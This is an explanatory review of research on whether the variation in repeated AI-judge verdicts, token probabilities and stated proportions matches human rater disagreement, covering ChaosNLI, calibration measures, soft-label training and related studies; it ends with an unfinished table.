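# Do disagreements among sampled AI judgments track real human disagreement?

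## Sampled AI judgments and human disagreement: the background

A language model can grade text as well as write it. It can pick the better of two answers to a question, score an essay or online comment from 1 to 10, or give it a label such as "hateful". A model that does this in place of a person is called a judge, and the people who label, score or compare the same texts are called raters.

AI judges are cheap and fast, and they have taken over much of the work of human raters. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, list text classification and labelling preferred chatbot answers among these jobs. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, adds public leaderboards and the training of new models. In training, a judge's verdicts can feed into the reward, a score for each of the model's answers that guides what the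 model learns.

An AI judge often gives different verdicts when it is run several times on the same item, and people judging that item also disagree. If the judge splits 60/40 on a comment, the public might split similarly. If such splits do match, a developer could find contested items by running a model a few dozen times, then send those items to human reviewers or handle their rewards differently. If they don't match, the developer will assume that people disagree when only the model's verdicts vary or, probably worse, that people agree because the model's verdicts are consistent.

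### Three sources of spread

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls the choice. At 1 the software samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and at 0 it always takes the most probable one. The simplest way to get a spread of judgments is therefore to run the same prompt repeatedly at a temperature above zero and record each answer's vote share, which is the fraction of runs that give that answer.

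Yagubyan ran two small OpenAI models this way, 50 times each on 29 pairs of answers. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority verdict for that pair. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but more than a quarter of the pairs exceeded 20%. Yagubyan probably raised the average by choosing pairs of nearly equal quality and by shuffling the order of the two answers between runs, since some verdicts may have changed because of the order. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the variation but did not remove it.

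A second method reads the judge's probabilities directly instead of sampling verdicts. If a judge must answer with a score from 1 to 9, the probabilities it gives those nine tokens form a distribution. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the mean of this distribution with its most probable score. The mean picked the better answer more accurately in 92 of 120 comparisons, so the probabilities evidently contain information that a single verdict omits.

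When the judge answers at once, its token probabilities match the vote shares that very many runs at temperature 1 would produce. The two methods differ when the judge first writes out an explanation (chain of thought). The explanation usually determines the verdict before the judge states it, so the probabilities concentrate on one answer. For OpenAI's GPT-4o scoring single answers from a standard test set, Wang and colleagues measured an average standard deviation of 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Repeated runs can recover some of the lost variation because each run may write a different explanation.

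The remaining method is to poll a panel of several different models. Yagubyan's two judges reached the same majority verdict on 76% of the pairs. A panel can reveal differences in training that resampling one model cannot, but its members may also share mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examines this problem, which a later section discusses.

Early evidence suggests that the spread in an AI judge's judgments follows the spread in people's only weakly, if at all. Wang and colleagues correlated the standard deviation of human judgments with that of the judge's token probabilities on 961 answer comparisons that several people had judged. Depending on the prompt, the rank correlation was between 0.19 and 0.27 for GPT-4o and between −0.04 and 0.24 for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) gives a similar account of more recent work on model-made labels, which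 finds partial alignment with human disagreement and differences between models.

### Asking for the proportion instead

One can also ask the model directly what share of people would call a comment hateful. Its reply, a stated proportion, describes the division in a single answer, whereas the three spreads above are measured across several answers.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, instructed GPT-4o to return A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It returned A in all 200 separate calls, but when asked to describe the distribution, it gave 70/30. The prompt contained those numbers, so their test on 100 questions from American opinion surveys is more informative. They estimated the public's answers in two ways, by having the model answer in the role of many different people and by asking it once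 for the proportions. They measured the error by total variation distance, the fraction of responses that would have to move from one option to another to make the estimate match the real result. The average error was 0.46 for role-playing and 0.22 for the stated proportions, which is smaller but still sizeable.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, found the same pattern with older models. GPT-4's stated proportions differed from the opinions of various social groups by 0.229, and its token probabilities differed by 0.550. Spreading the responses evenly over all the options, which requires no knowledge of anyone's opinions, gave an error of 0.363. The training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant seems to explain part of this pattern. Jang and colleagues tested one open model, OLMo-2, at different stages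 of that training and found that its sampling error on simple made-up distributions grew from 0.236 to 0.442.

When an AI judge is repeatedly asked to pick the better answer, its vote share measures how stable its own verdict is, since it hasn't been told to act as a randomly chosen member of the public. Whether that stability goes with human agreement is an empirical question.

### Why people disagree

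Researchers in language processing long treated disagreements between human raters as error. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, objected that many disagreements arise even though every rater has given their best judgment, and she reserved the word "error" for slips of attention and the like. Later papers group the causes differently, but the causes are much the same. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) has four categories: differences between raters, problems in the text, unclear task descriptions and true randomness. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, use three, which are the data, the task and the rater. Readers cannot tell from the labels alone which of these causes produced a disagreement.

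Suppose 100 raters each choose between two labels for an item, and they split 60 to 40. Carelessness alone could produce this split. If 80 of them click at random, they would be expected to divide 40 to 40, and if the other 20 read properly and agree, they bring one side to 60. Few groups of raters are that careless, but Xu and Jurgens cite research on four language tasks in which raters gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time.

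Ambiguous text can produce the same numbers for a different reason. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about taking a "bitch" out, which may be a threat against a woman or a plan to walk a dog. If 60 raters read it as a threat and 40 as a plan to walk a dog, the split is 60/40, though all 100 might agree if they knew the context.

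Raters sometimes disagree because of gaps in their instructions. In "Berlin decided", the city's name stands for a government, and raters whose guidelines don't cover such cases may mark it as a place or as an organisation. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) treats ambiguity as an interaction between the item and the guidelines, which fits this case well because one more line in the guidelines would end the disagreement without changing the text.

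Differences in taste are another source of disagreement. Nobody expects everyone to have the same favourite colour or food, and in a group of 100 people, 60 may prefer a short chatbot answer and 40 a detailed one.

Raters who understand an item the same way can still disagree because they want different things. This is value conflict. Khurana and colleagues give the example of the comment "I hate boomers", which everyone understands, though raters dispute whether a generation can be the target of hate speech at all. Stricter guidelines could produce uniform labels here too, but only by taking a side. Value conflict tends to be systematic in a way that carelessness is not. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) cites work in which feminist and anti-racist activists differed systematically from crowd workers over what counted as hate speech.

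A researcher can't tell these cases apart from the count alone, but could do so by asking the same 100 people again. The total may well come out at 60/40 both times, but only the careless raters will have changed sides. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, writes the variance of a single label as the sum of the real variance between raters and the average noise within each rater. A dataset with one label per rater per item yields only that sum.

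Raters can also review their own disagreements. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, raters classified each disagreement as an error, a subjective difference, or a pair of answers that could both be right. Before this review, they had given identical answers on between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. With errors corrected and compatible answers counted as agreement, they agreed on at least 72% of comments for every question. Most of the remaining disagreement came from different readings of the comment that each side could accept as valid. A good part of the raw disagreement in that dataset therefore came from errors or compatible answers, and an AI judge that reproduced it would have reproduced the raters' mistakes.

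Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) stress in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that finding the cause of a disagreement matters in practice because different causes need different remedies. They also warn that raters can agree and all be wrong, for instance because they misread a vague instruction in the same way. A later section covers how often each cause occurs in preferences about chatbot answers.

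### Majority votes and soft labels

The older practice was to have several raters label each item, keep the most common label, and discard the rest. Dawid and Skene's well-known 1979 refinement estimates each rater's error rates and uses them to infer the most likely true label. Xu and Jurgens point out that such methods still assume each item has one hidden true label, so they can only treat disagreement as a sign of unreliable raters.

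Voting works where that assumption holds, as in Plank's example of deciding whether an image contains a bird. The majority recovers what the attentive raters saw in the careless 60/40 split above, but it discards the considered view of 40 people in the dispute over "boomers". Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues note a less obvious problem. Different raters usually see different items, so a change of raters alone can cause the same phrase to be labeled hate speech in one sentence and harmless in the next.

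A soft label keeps the proportions, so the item above would get (0.6, 0.4) instead of (1, 0). Under cross-entropy, the usual training penalty for classifiers, a model does best on this item by predicting 0.6, whereas the majority label pushes its prediction towards 1. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) reports that soft labels reduced average model confidence only slightly, to 0.89, with preliminary signs that the reduction occurs where it should, on the highly ambiguous items.

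Soft labels preserve errors along with real disagreement, and they need many raters. If 60% of a population would choose a label, the share who choose it in a random sample has a standard error of about 0.22 with five raters and about 0.05 with 100. The ChaosNLI dataset is especially useful for this question because it has 100 labels for every sentence pair.

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, write that researchers first saw disagreement as noise and then as a useful signal, and argue that researchers should now preserve it for its own sake. However, they observe that the datasets used to train chatbots on human preferences still routinely collapse several labels into one, and that judges often have to name a single winner even where preferences diverge.

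### Ignorance and division

An AI judge might estimate a 50/50 split on whether a comment is harmful because people really are evenly divided. It might also give that estimate because the comment uses slang that was rare in its training data, leaving it no basis for favoring either side. Statisticians call the division of opinion itself aleatoric uncertainty. Collecting more labels measures this division more precisely but doesn't reduce it. Not knowing how opinion is divided is epistemic uncertainty, which more labels do reduce. For example, fifty labels on the slang comment might show that 48 people find it harmless.

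Lail concludes that a judge that correctly predicts an evenly split public has made no error, however uncertain its output looks. Lail also concludes that averaging over repeated calls, the standard remedy for unstable judges, treats all their variation as noise, when some of it may reflect a real division. However, Lail's aleatoric component includes the raters' inconsistency, since that too will affect the next label, so high aleatoric uncertainty is not evidence of value conflict on its own. The formula that separates the two uncertainties appears later, with the experiment on weighted dice.

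### Two tests of a match

Researchers mostly use two measures to compare the spread of a judge's answers with the spread of people's answers, and Ni and colleagues define both for items with a yes-or-no label. If a share p of raters answer yes to an item, the variance of their answers is p(1 − p), which is 0 when they are unanimous and highest, at 0.25, when they split evenly. The variance of the judge's answers is calculated the same way, using the share of its answers that are yes.

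Variance correlation is the Pearson correlation, across items, between the raters' variance and the judge's. It is high when the judge's answers vary most on the items that divide people most. Distribution distance is the average absolute gap between the raters' share and the judge's, and it measures how closely the judge's proportions match the raters'. With two labels, it equals the total variation distance used in the survey experiments and runs from 0 to 1. Some authors, including Lail, sum the gaps over all labels without halving, so their scale runs from 0 to 2.

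The first two rows below are Ni and colleagues' illustration. The third is added because, with only two items, any correlation is exactly 1 or −1 as long as the variances differ.

| Item | Raters' share | Judge's share | Raters' variance | Judge's variance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

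The variance correlation is 1 on items A and B, and 0.89 with C included, yet the judge is off by 30 percentage points on both contested items. It would therefore work well for ranking items by how divisive they are, but using its 10% for item A as the size of the minority would miss three-quarters of the people in it.

Variance correlation also doesn't reflect which verdict is more common, because the variance is the same for p and 1 − p. If 20% of raters and 80% of the judge's runs call a comment hateful, the variances are equal even though the majority verdicts are opposite.

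Distribution distance can also mislead. Suppose raters are unanimous on 90 of 100 items and evenly split on the other 10. A judge that gives the same answer every time it is sampled on an item, and matches the raters wherever they agree, has an average gap of only 0.05, even though its answers show none of the raters' disagreement. For this reason, Ni and colleagues also compute the distance on a separate set of items where at least a third of the raters were in the minority.

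## One hundred labels per sentence pair: what calibration means when people disagree

To test whether a judge's proportions match people's, a researcher first needs to measure people's proportions accurately. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) provides this measurement in ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 human labels for each of 4,645 items. Most of the items are sentence pairs from natural language inference, a standard reading test in which the rater reads a premise and decides whether a hypothesis is definitely correct (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Later sections use ChaosNLI to test a panel of nine models and a method for choosing which items need expert labels.

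Of these pairs, 1,514 come from the SNLI dataset and 1,599 from the MNLI dataset. SNLI's premises are image captions, while MNLI's come from a wider range of speech and writing, as *SHALA-LLM* (2026) explains. Nie and colleagues chose pairs on which only three of the five original raters had agreed, so these two parts overstate how often people disagree about ordinary sentences. The other 1,532 items are the whole development set of a third dataset, αNLI, in which raters choose which of two events better explains how a short story reached its ending.

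One SNLI premise describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute. The hypothesis is that the person "is falling to safety with the parachute". Fifty raters chose entailment and fifty chose neutral. The official label was entailment, based on an earlier vote of three to two.

The new majority differed from the original label on 25% of the SNLI items, 32% of the MNLI items and 11% of the αNLI items. Some reversals were lopsided. In one, three of the five original raters had accepted that a woman wearing headphones on a bench was listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new raters chose neutral. But chance alone can produce many reversals. If 60% of people prefer one of two labels, most of a random group of five will choose the other label 32% of the time.

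Careless raters could have produced some of the spread, so Nie and colleagues gave every rater an entry test, then mixed easy items with known answers into the work and blocked anyone who scored below 75% on them. Average accuracy on the easy items levelled off at around 92%, which suggests that some carelessness remained. The researchers also told unsure raters to pick the best category, so a 50/50 split may come from two groups who were each sure of their answer or from 100 people who each hesitated. The disputes are mostly about how to read a sentence, so ChaosNLI provides a lot of evidence about ambiguity but very little about value conflict.

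The proportions are at least repeatable. A second group of 100 raters labelled 200 items from each part, and Nie and colleagues compared the two groups by Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The distance was 0.06 on SNLI and 0.07 on MNLI. The best of nine language models from that period was 0.22 away from the raters on SNLI and 0.31 away on MNLI. Giving every label a probability of one third would have been 0.30 away on MNLI, so none of the models beat a guess that ignores the text there.

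### The trouble with calibrating to the majority

A classifier is calibrated in the usual sense if its confidence matches how often it is right. Among items where its top label has a probability of 0.9, that label should be correct 90% of the time. The standard measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of items in each bin:

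ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

A prediction usually counts as "correct" here if it matches the raters' majority label. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is the wrong target for items people genuinely disagree on.

Suppose raters split 60/40 on every item in a test, and a model always outputs 0.6 and 0.4 to match. Scored against the majority label, the model has an accuracy of 1 but a confidence of 0.6, so its ECE is 0.4, even though its probabilities match the raters' split exactly. To bring the error to zero while still choosing the majority label, it would have to output 1.0 on every item, as if the raters were unanimous. If "correct" instead meant agreeing with one randomly chosen rater, the original outputs would be right 60% of the time and the error would be zero.

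Baan and colleagues ran this comparison on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI. An "oracle" that returned the raters' own proportions had an ECE of 0.25, which implies that the majority label received about 75% of the votes on average. RoBERTa, an ordinary classifier trained on SNLI, had an accuracy of 74% and an ECE of 0.14, so it counted as better calibrated than the oracle by the standard measure.

ECE is still useful. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024) distinguishes the chance that a model is wrong from the share of people who would give each answer. A question-answering system that should stay silent when it is likely to be wrong needs an estimate of the chance of error. By that standard, the 60/40 model is underconfident, because it always picks the majority label. But anyone who uses a judge's vote share to estimate how people divide needs it to match the share of people who give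 each answer, and a low ECE against majority labels is not evidence that it does.

### Comparing item by item

Baan and colleagues propose three replacements, all of which compare the model with the raters on each item:

- **Class frequency:** the total variation distance between the model's probabilities and the raters' proportions. This is the distribution distance of the previous section, extended to three labels.
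- **Ranking:** the share of items on which the model puts all the labels in the same order as the raters do.
- **Entropy:** the model's entropy minus the raters' entropy. A negative value means that the model is more decided than people are.

They used these measures to examine temperature scaling, the standard remedy for overconfidence. It divides a classifier's raw scores by a single number T before converting them to probabilities, so a T above 1 flattens every prediction. With two labels and T = 2, a prediction of 0.90 becomes 0.75.

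| Measure on the SNLI part | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, scaled | Raters' own proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Same ranking as raters | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Average entropy gap, ignoring sign | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Total variation distance | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

Scaling removed most of the ECE but hardly moved the model's probabilities towards the raters' proportions, even though Baan and colleagues had tuned T on the test data to give the method its best chance. Because T is the same for every item, scaling can't treat contested items differently from clear ones. At T = 2, a prediction of 0.99 on a unanimous item falls to 0.91, which worsens a good match. Baan and colleagues found fewer very bad matches after scaling, but also fewer near-perfect ones. The typical entropy gap went from −0.26 to +0.12, meaning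 the model's probabilities went from too concentrated to too spread out.

*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) shows that fitting T to the raters' proportions instead of their majority labels helps. Dogah tested three image classifiers on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with about 51 labels each, and three language models on each of the SNLI and MNLI parts of ChaosNLI. He scored them with the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual proportions. For example, predicting 80/20 when raters split 60/40 scores 0.08.

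The temperature fitted to majority labels did worse in all nine cases. This is to be expected because the other temperature was fitted to the kind of target used for scoring, so the size of the gap is more informative than its direction. The gap averaged 0.003 for images and 0.079 for sentence pairs. For the sentence pairs, the temperature that matched the raters was 2.2 to 3.5 times as high as the one fitted to majority labels.

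Dogah also finds that the gap grows with model size on the SNLI part, from 0.045 to 0.053. That trend is doubtful because the largest model was right on only 53% of these items, against 75% for the smallest, and always giving the most common label would score about 54%. All the language models were tiny by current standards, with at most 340 million parameters. A later section covers calibrators built for AI judges.

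### Training on the proportions

Temperature scaling adjusts a finished model. One can also train the model on soft labels from the start. If p_c is the share of raters who chose label c, and q_c is the model's probability for it, the cross-entropy loss on an item is

H(p, q) = −Σ p_c log q_c = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The entropy of the raters' labels, H(p), doesn't depend on the model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the mismatch between the raters' distribution, p, and the model's, q, and is zero only when the two are equal. On an item where raters split 60/40, the expected loss is 0.67 if the model predicts 0.6 for the majority label, 0.98 if it predicts 0.9, and 1.85 if it predicts 0.99. Training on only the majority label reverses that order, so 0.99 gets the lowest loss of the three.

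Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) introduced CIFAR-10H in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* and trained eight kinds of image classifier on the proportions of people who chose each label. Compared with training on single labels, this raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on photographs similar to the training images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on less familiar ones, such as zebras under the label "horse". Cross-entropy against the true labels fell by 29% and 38% respectively, partly because the models trained on proportions were much less confident when they were wrong.

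Some of this gain might have come from correcting bad labels, since collecting many labels can change the majority label as well as record disagreement. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* controls for this by comparing soft labels with the new majority labels from the same raters, about six per image. On handwritten digits that divided the raters, soft labels still improved the strongest of three networks from 69.8% to 73.7%. The larger benefit was better calibration on the difficult images.

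The gains for sentence pairs are modest. In *Embracing Ambiguity*, Meissner, Thumwanit and colleagues (2021) trained a model on the five original labels per item and tested it on ChaosNLI. Compared with training on the majority label for the same items, this lowered the Jensen–Shannon score from 0.231 to 0.189 on SNLI and from 0.302 to 0.262 on MNLI, and raised accuracy by 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, respectively.

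Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, trained a model on ChaosNLI's own 100-label proportions. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3%, and KL divergence fell 13%, from 0.367 to 0.319. (Their abstract gives an average reduction of 32% over three datasets, but their results table shows 13%, 16% and 32%.) They also checked whether the model was most uncertain on the items that most divided people. The correlation between the model's entropy and the raters' entropy rose from 0.13 to 0.28, which is still low for a model trained on the best human proportions available. But they trained only a small network on top of fixed text representations, so a model trained in full might do better.

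### When there are few raters

Most datasets have three to five labels per item, not 100. If a population splits 60/40 on an item, three people drawn from it will all agree 28% of the time, and their "soft" label will then be the same as a hard label. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) found only slight gains from soft labels with three to five raters, and the models' confidence barely changed.

*Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares training on soft labels with training on individual hard labels drawn from the raters' votes. With full distributions, both methods had a calibration error of 0.019, against 0.082 for majority labels. This tie fits the formula, since the average loss over the drawn labels equals the soft-label loss. With few raters, soft labels did worse than the drawn labels in all 12 comparisons.

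Muscato, Bushipaka and colleagues (2025) report an apparent success with three raters in *Embracing Diversity*, where they classified whether news articles supported or opposed a claim. Soft labels raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 57.2 to 61.9, but the test set had only 139 articles. When they replaced the human labels with labels from three language models, F1 was 19.1 with both hard and soft labels, which is what a classifier gets by giving every article the same label. The experiment therefore can't show whether the models' disagreements contained anything useful.

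More labels per item also means fewer items for the same money. Meissner and colleagues concede that, for a fixed total number of labels, ordinary training on more items would probably perform better. One way to save money is to get more information from each rater. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) collects a soft label from each of six raters per image. People are poor at giving numerical probabilities, so *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* used "yes", "no" and "unsure" for each digit. Soft labels also complicate the study of disagreement, because six people who each feel 60/40 about an image are not divided in the way that two opposing camps are.

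### Predicting disagreement in a competition

Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report results from 15 teams in the 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition, which used four shared datasets. Teams could predict the proportion of raters choosing each label, the label each individual rater would choose, or both. The organisers dropped cross-entropy because earlier work had found that it behaves counterintuitively, and instead scored predicted proportions by their distance from the raters' actual proportions. For ratings on a scale, they used Wasserstein distance, which accounts for both how much probability must move to match the raters' proportions and how far.

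| Dataset | Raters per item | Best score | Commonest training distribution | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, rated 1 to 6 | 4 to 6 | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.54 |
| Irony, yes or no | about 5 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Paraphrase, rated −5 to 5 | 4 | 0.98 | 3.23 | 3.35 |
| Language inference | up to 4 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

*Lower is better, and scores are comparable only within a row.*

The best systems clearly beat a fixed guess, but the margin on irony was small. The irony score adds the gaps for both labels, so halving it gives total variation distances of 0.21 for the winner and 0.26 for the fixed guess. With so few raters, no system could have scored close to zero. If the population splits 60/40 on an item, even a perfect prediction of that split would differ from the proportion among five sampled raters by 0.17 on average.

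The three top-ranked systems all predicted each rater's labels and then added up the predictions. The overall winner, a language model, was given examples of each rater's earlier labels, which helped far more than the rater's age, gender or other demographic details. Every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, and the same four people did all the labelling on the paraphrase and inference datasets. These results show that a system can learn the habits of particular raters, but an AI judge asked about the public has no earlier labels to learn from.

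One team found that averaging several outputs from a language model, or taking a majority vote among them, reliably improved its predictions. Selecting the best output, a method that works well in mathematics, did not.

### How much of the variation is error?

All of this assumes the raters' proportions are worth matching, which depends on how many minority labels are mistakes. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) measured this on 500 items from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI. Four trained raters labelled each item and wrote a sentence explaining each label. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if none of the raters who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

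One item pairs the premise that the price of a newspaper preprint "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents" with the hypothesis that preprints can cost as much as $5. The raters gave all three labels, but the entailment and contradiction labels came from misreadings. On review, the two raters who had chosen those labels withdrew their explanations, leaving only neutral.

However, only 129 of the 878 different labels the raters had given across the 500 items (14.7%) were counted as errors. After the rejected labels were removed, an average of 1.5 valid labels per item remained, and agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The true error rate could be higher, since raters may defend their own mistakes, or lower, since some may have changed their minds after reading a persuasive alternative. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the two rounds to separate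 item difficulty from stable differences between raters.

Labels that few people choose are more likely to be wrong, but deleting them would also remove many valid minority readings. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested how well popularity identifies errors by ranking the 878 labels from least to most popular among ChaosNLI's 100 raters. This ranking had an average precision of 32.5, compared with 14.7 for a random ranking and 100 for a perfect one. Judgments from the three other trained raters, who could read the explanations when the ChaosNLI raters could not, scored 46.5.

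## One judge asked many times: hate speech, emotions and chatbot answers

A judge that has to choose between two labels computes a raw score for each, called a logit. If it answers at once, it picks the higher-scoring label with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

where d is the gap between the logits and T is the temperature. With a gap of 1, the label's expected vote share is 0.88 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.73 at 1 and 0.62 at 2. The judge's preference is the same in all three cases, and so is the public's opinion. For any one item, then, at most one temperature makes the vote share equal the share of people who agree, and a different item may need a different temperature.

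Temperature matters less when the judge strongly prefers one answer. With a gap of 5, the share is above 0.99 at a temperature of 1 and 0.92 at a temperature of 2. The formula doesn't apply if the judge writes an explanation before its verdict, because temperature then affects every word of the explanation as well as the verdict.

Taking only a few votes adds sampling error. If a judge gives an answer 70% of the time, its share in ten votes has a standard error of about 0.14, so six or eight votes out of ten would be unremarkable. A judge that gives the minority answer 10% of the time will look unanimous in 35% of sets of ten. Yagubyan found that 11 runs were enough, on average, for the majority verdict to match that of 50 runs with 95% probability. Measuring the share itself takes many more runs, about 80 to estimate a share of 0.7 to within 0.1 at 95% confidence.

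### Ten votes against one stated proportion

Ni and colleagues compared vote shares with stated proportions on three kinds of text. The first dataset contains posts from the social network Gab that raters had marked as hate speech or not. The second, GoEmotions, is a set of Reddit comments, from which they made three yes-or-no questions about whether a comment expresses positive emotions, negative emotions, or ambiguous ones such as surprise. The third, HelpSteer2, contains pairs of chatbot answers and people's preferences between them. They kept only items with at least four labels, since a lone dissenter among three raters may have misclicked. Each of the five questions had a test set of 1,000 random items and another of 200 divided items, where the minority included at least two raters and at least a third of the item's raters.

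Ni and colleagues tested models with between 8 billion and 671 billion parameters. At each size, they used an ordinary assistant, with and without written reasoning, and a reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1 family. Every model received the raters' own guidelines and an instruction to consider why people might disagree. To get vote shares, the researchers ran each prompt ten times at a temperature of 0.7, or 0.6 for the reasoning models. To get stated proportions, they asked the models what share of raters would say yes. They compared the two methods on 120 matched pairs of results, leaving out the largest models because sampling them cost too much.

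Stated proportions had the higher variance correlation in 95% of these comparisons. They also had the smaller distribution distance in 92.5% of comparisons on random items and 98.3% on divided items. Sampling was usually better at predicting the majority label, with stated proportions doing better in only 28% of comparisons.

The table gives the variance correlation averaged over the four model sizes and three ways of reasoning, with no example items in the prompt. The last column shows DeBERTa-V3, a small classifier that Ni and colleagues trained on raters' proportions for 1,250 to 2,000 items.

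| Question | Vote shares | Stated proportions | Fitted classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Negative emotion | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Positive emotion | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Better chatbot answer | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

On the first four questions, the fitted classifier also beat the best single language model, which reached 0.46 on hate speech. The text therefore contained clues to where raters would disagree, and the much larger judges missed many of them. For chatbot answers, however, the classifier could barely predict which pairs would divide people, while the best language model reached 0.23.

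On the divided items, vote shares were 0.39 away from the raters' proportions on average, and stated proportions were 0.24 away. A judge that gave the raters' majority label in every run would be between 0.33 and 0.50 away, since that is the size of the minority. The sampled votes were about as far off as unanimous votes would have been. Stated proportions did better, but a guess of 50/50 on every item would have been at most 0.17 away. That guess has an unfair advantage because it relies on knowing that the items were selected for disagreement. The same advantage probably explains why the fitted classifiers got within about 0.1 on divided pairs of chatbot answers, since a model that has learned nothing about such pairs does best by predicting a nearly even split every time.

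### What the sampling prompt asked

The sampling prompt required the judge to predict how the majority of raters would label the item, rather than give its own verdict. Even a judge that could predict every split exactly should therefore give the majority label in all ten runs on every item. On a post where raters split 60/40, its vote share would be 1, which is 0.4 away from the raters' share, and its variance would be zero.

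Votes collected this way measure how sure the judge is about the majority label. Close calls are harder to predict, so this should be related to the raters' split, but only indirectly. It also helps explain why sampling was better at finding the majority label, which the judge was asked to predict. Small samples are a lesser problem, because ten draws from a perfectly matched 60/40 distribution would miss by 0.12 on average, far less than 0.39.

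A fairer test would have the judge answer as one randomly chosen rater. Jang and colleagues tried something similar with opinion surveys, but the role-played answers were still twice as far from the public's answers as the proportions the model stated directly. So a better prompt might narrow the gap Ni and colleagues found, but probably would not close it.

### Does reasoning hide disagreement?

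Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 learn partly from problems, mostly in mathematics and coding, whose answers a program can check. Ni and colleagues conclude that this training makes models worse at estimating disagreement where people are most divided. When models with and without this training stated proportions for the divided items, the reasoning models did better in only 18% of comparisons.

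According to the detailed results, that figure counts a reasoning model as the winner only if it beat the ordinary assistant of the same size both with and without written reasoning, so three equally good methods would each win about a third of the time. Counted separately, the reasoning models won 25 of 50 comparisons against assistants that answered immediately, but only 11 of 50 against assistants that reasoned in writing. This is evidence that reasoning models do worse than ordinary assistants asked to reason in writing, but not that they do worse than assistants that answer immediately.

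Making the reasoning models reason for longer rarely produced a significant improvement either. Ni and colleagues did this by replacing the marker that ends the models' reasoning with the word "Wait". They also read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, gave very different estimates. R1's reasoning was mostly based on the assumption that all raters would apply the guidelines in the same way. For example, it did not treat "the left" as a protected group, whereas V3's answer included the argument that people who identify with the left might find such posts offensive.

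The order is reversed when disagreement is measured by vote shares instead of stated proportions. Without examples in the prompt, the average variance correlation was 0.08 for assistants that answered at once, 0.11 for assistants that reasoned in writing and 0.14 for reasoning models. This is likely because each run can follow a different line of argument to a different verdict. All three correlations are low, but they don't suggest that reasoning training makes the votes less informative.

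Two other remedies had mixed results. Larger models predicted the majority label better than smaller ones in 87% of settings, but matched the raters more closely on divided items in only 57%. Adding five example items with the proportions of human raters who chose each label usually helped on hate speech but usually hurt on chatbot answers and ambiguous emotions.

### Score spreads for chatbot answers

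Wang and colleagues asked judges for their own assessments and read the token probabilities, so their results avoid both the majority prompt and the error from small samples. The correlations on the MT-Bench comparisons, given earlier, were still weak. Surprisingly, GPT-4o's spread was related to human disagreement about which of two answers was better even when the model had scored each answer separately.

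They also tested 1,000 answers from HelpSteer2 that several people had rated from 0 to 4 on five qualities. The table shows the rank correlation between the standard deviation of the human ratings and that of the judge's probabilities.

| Quality | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
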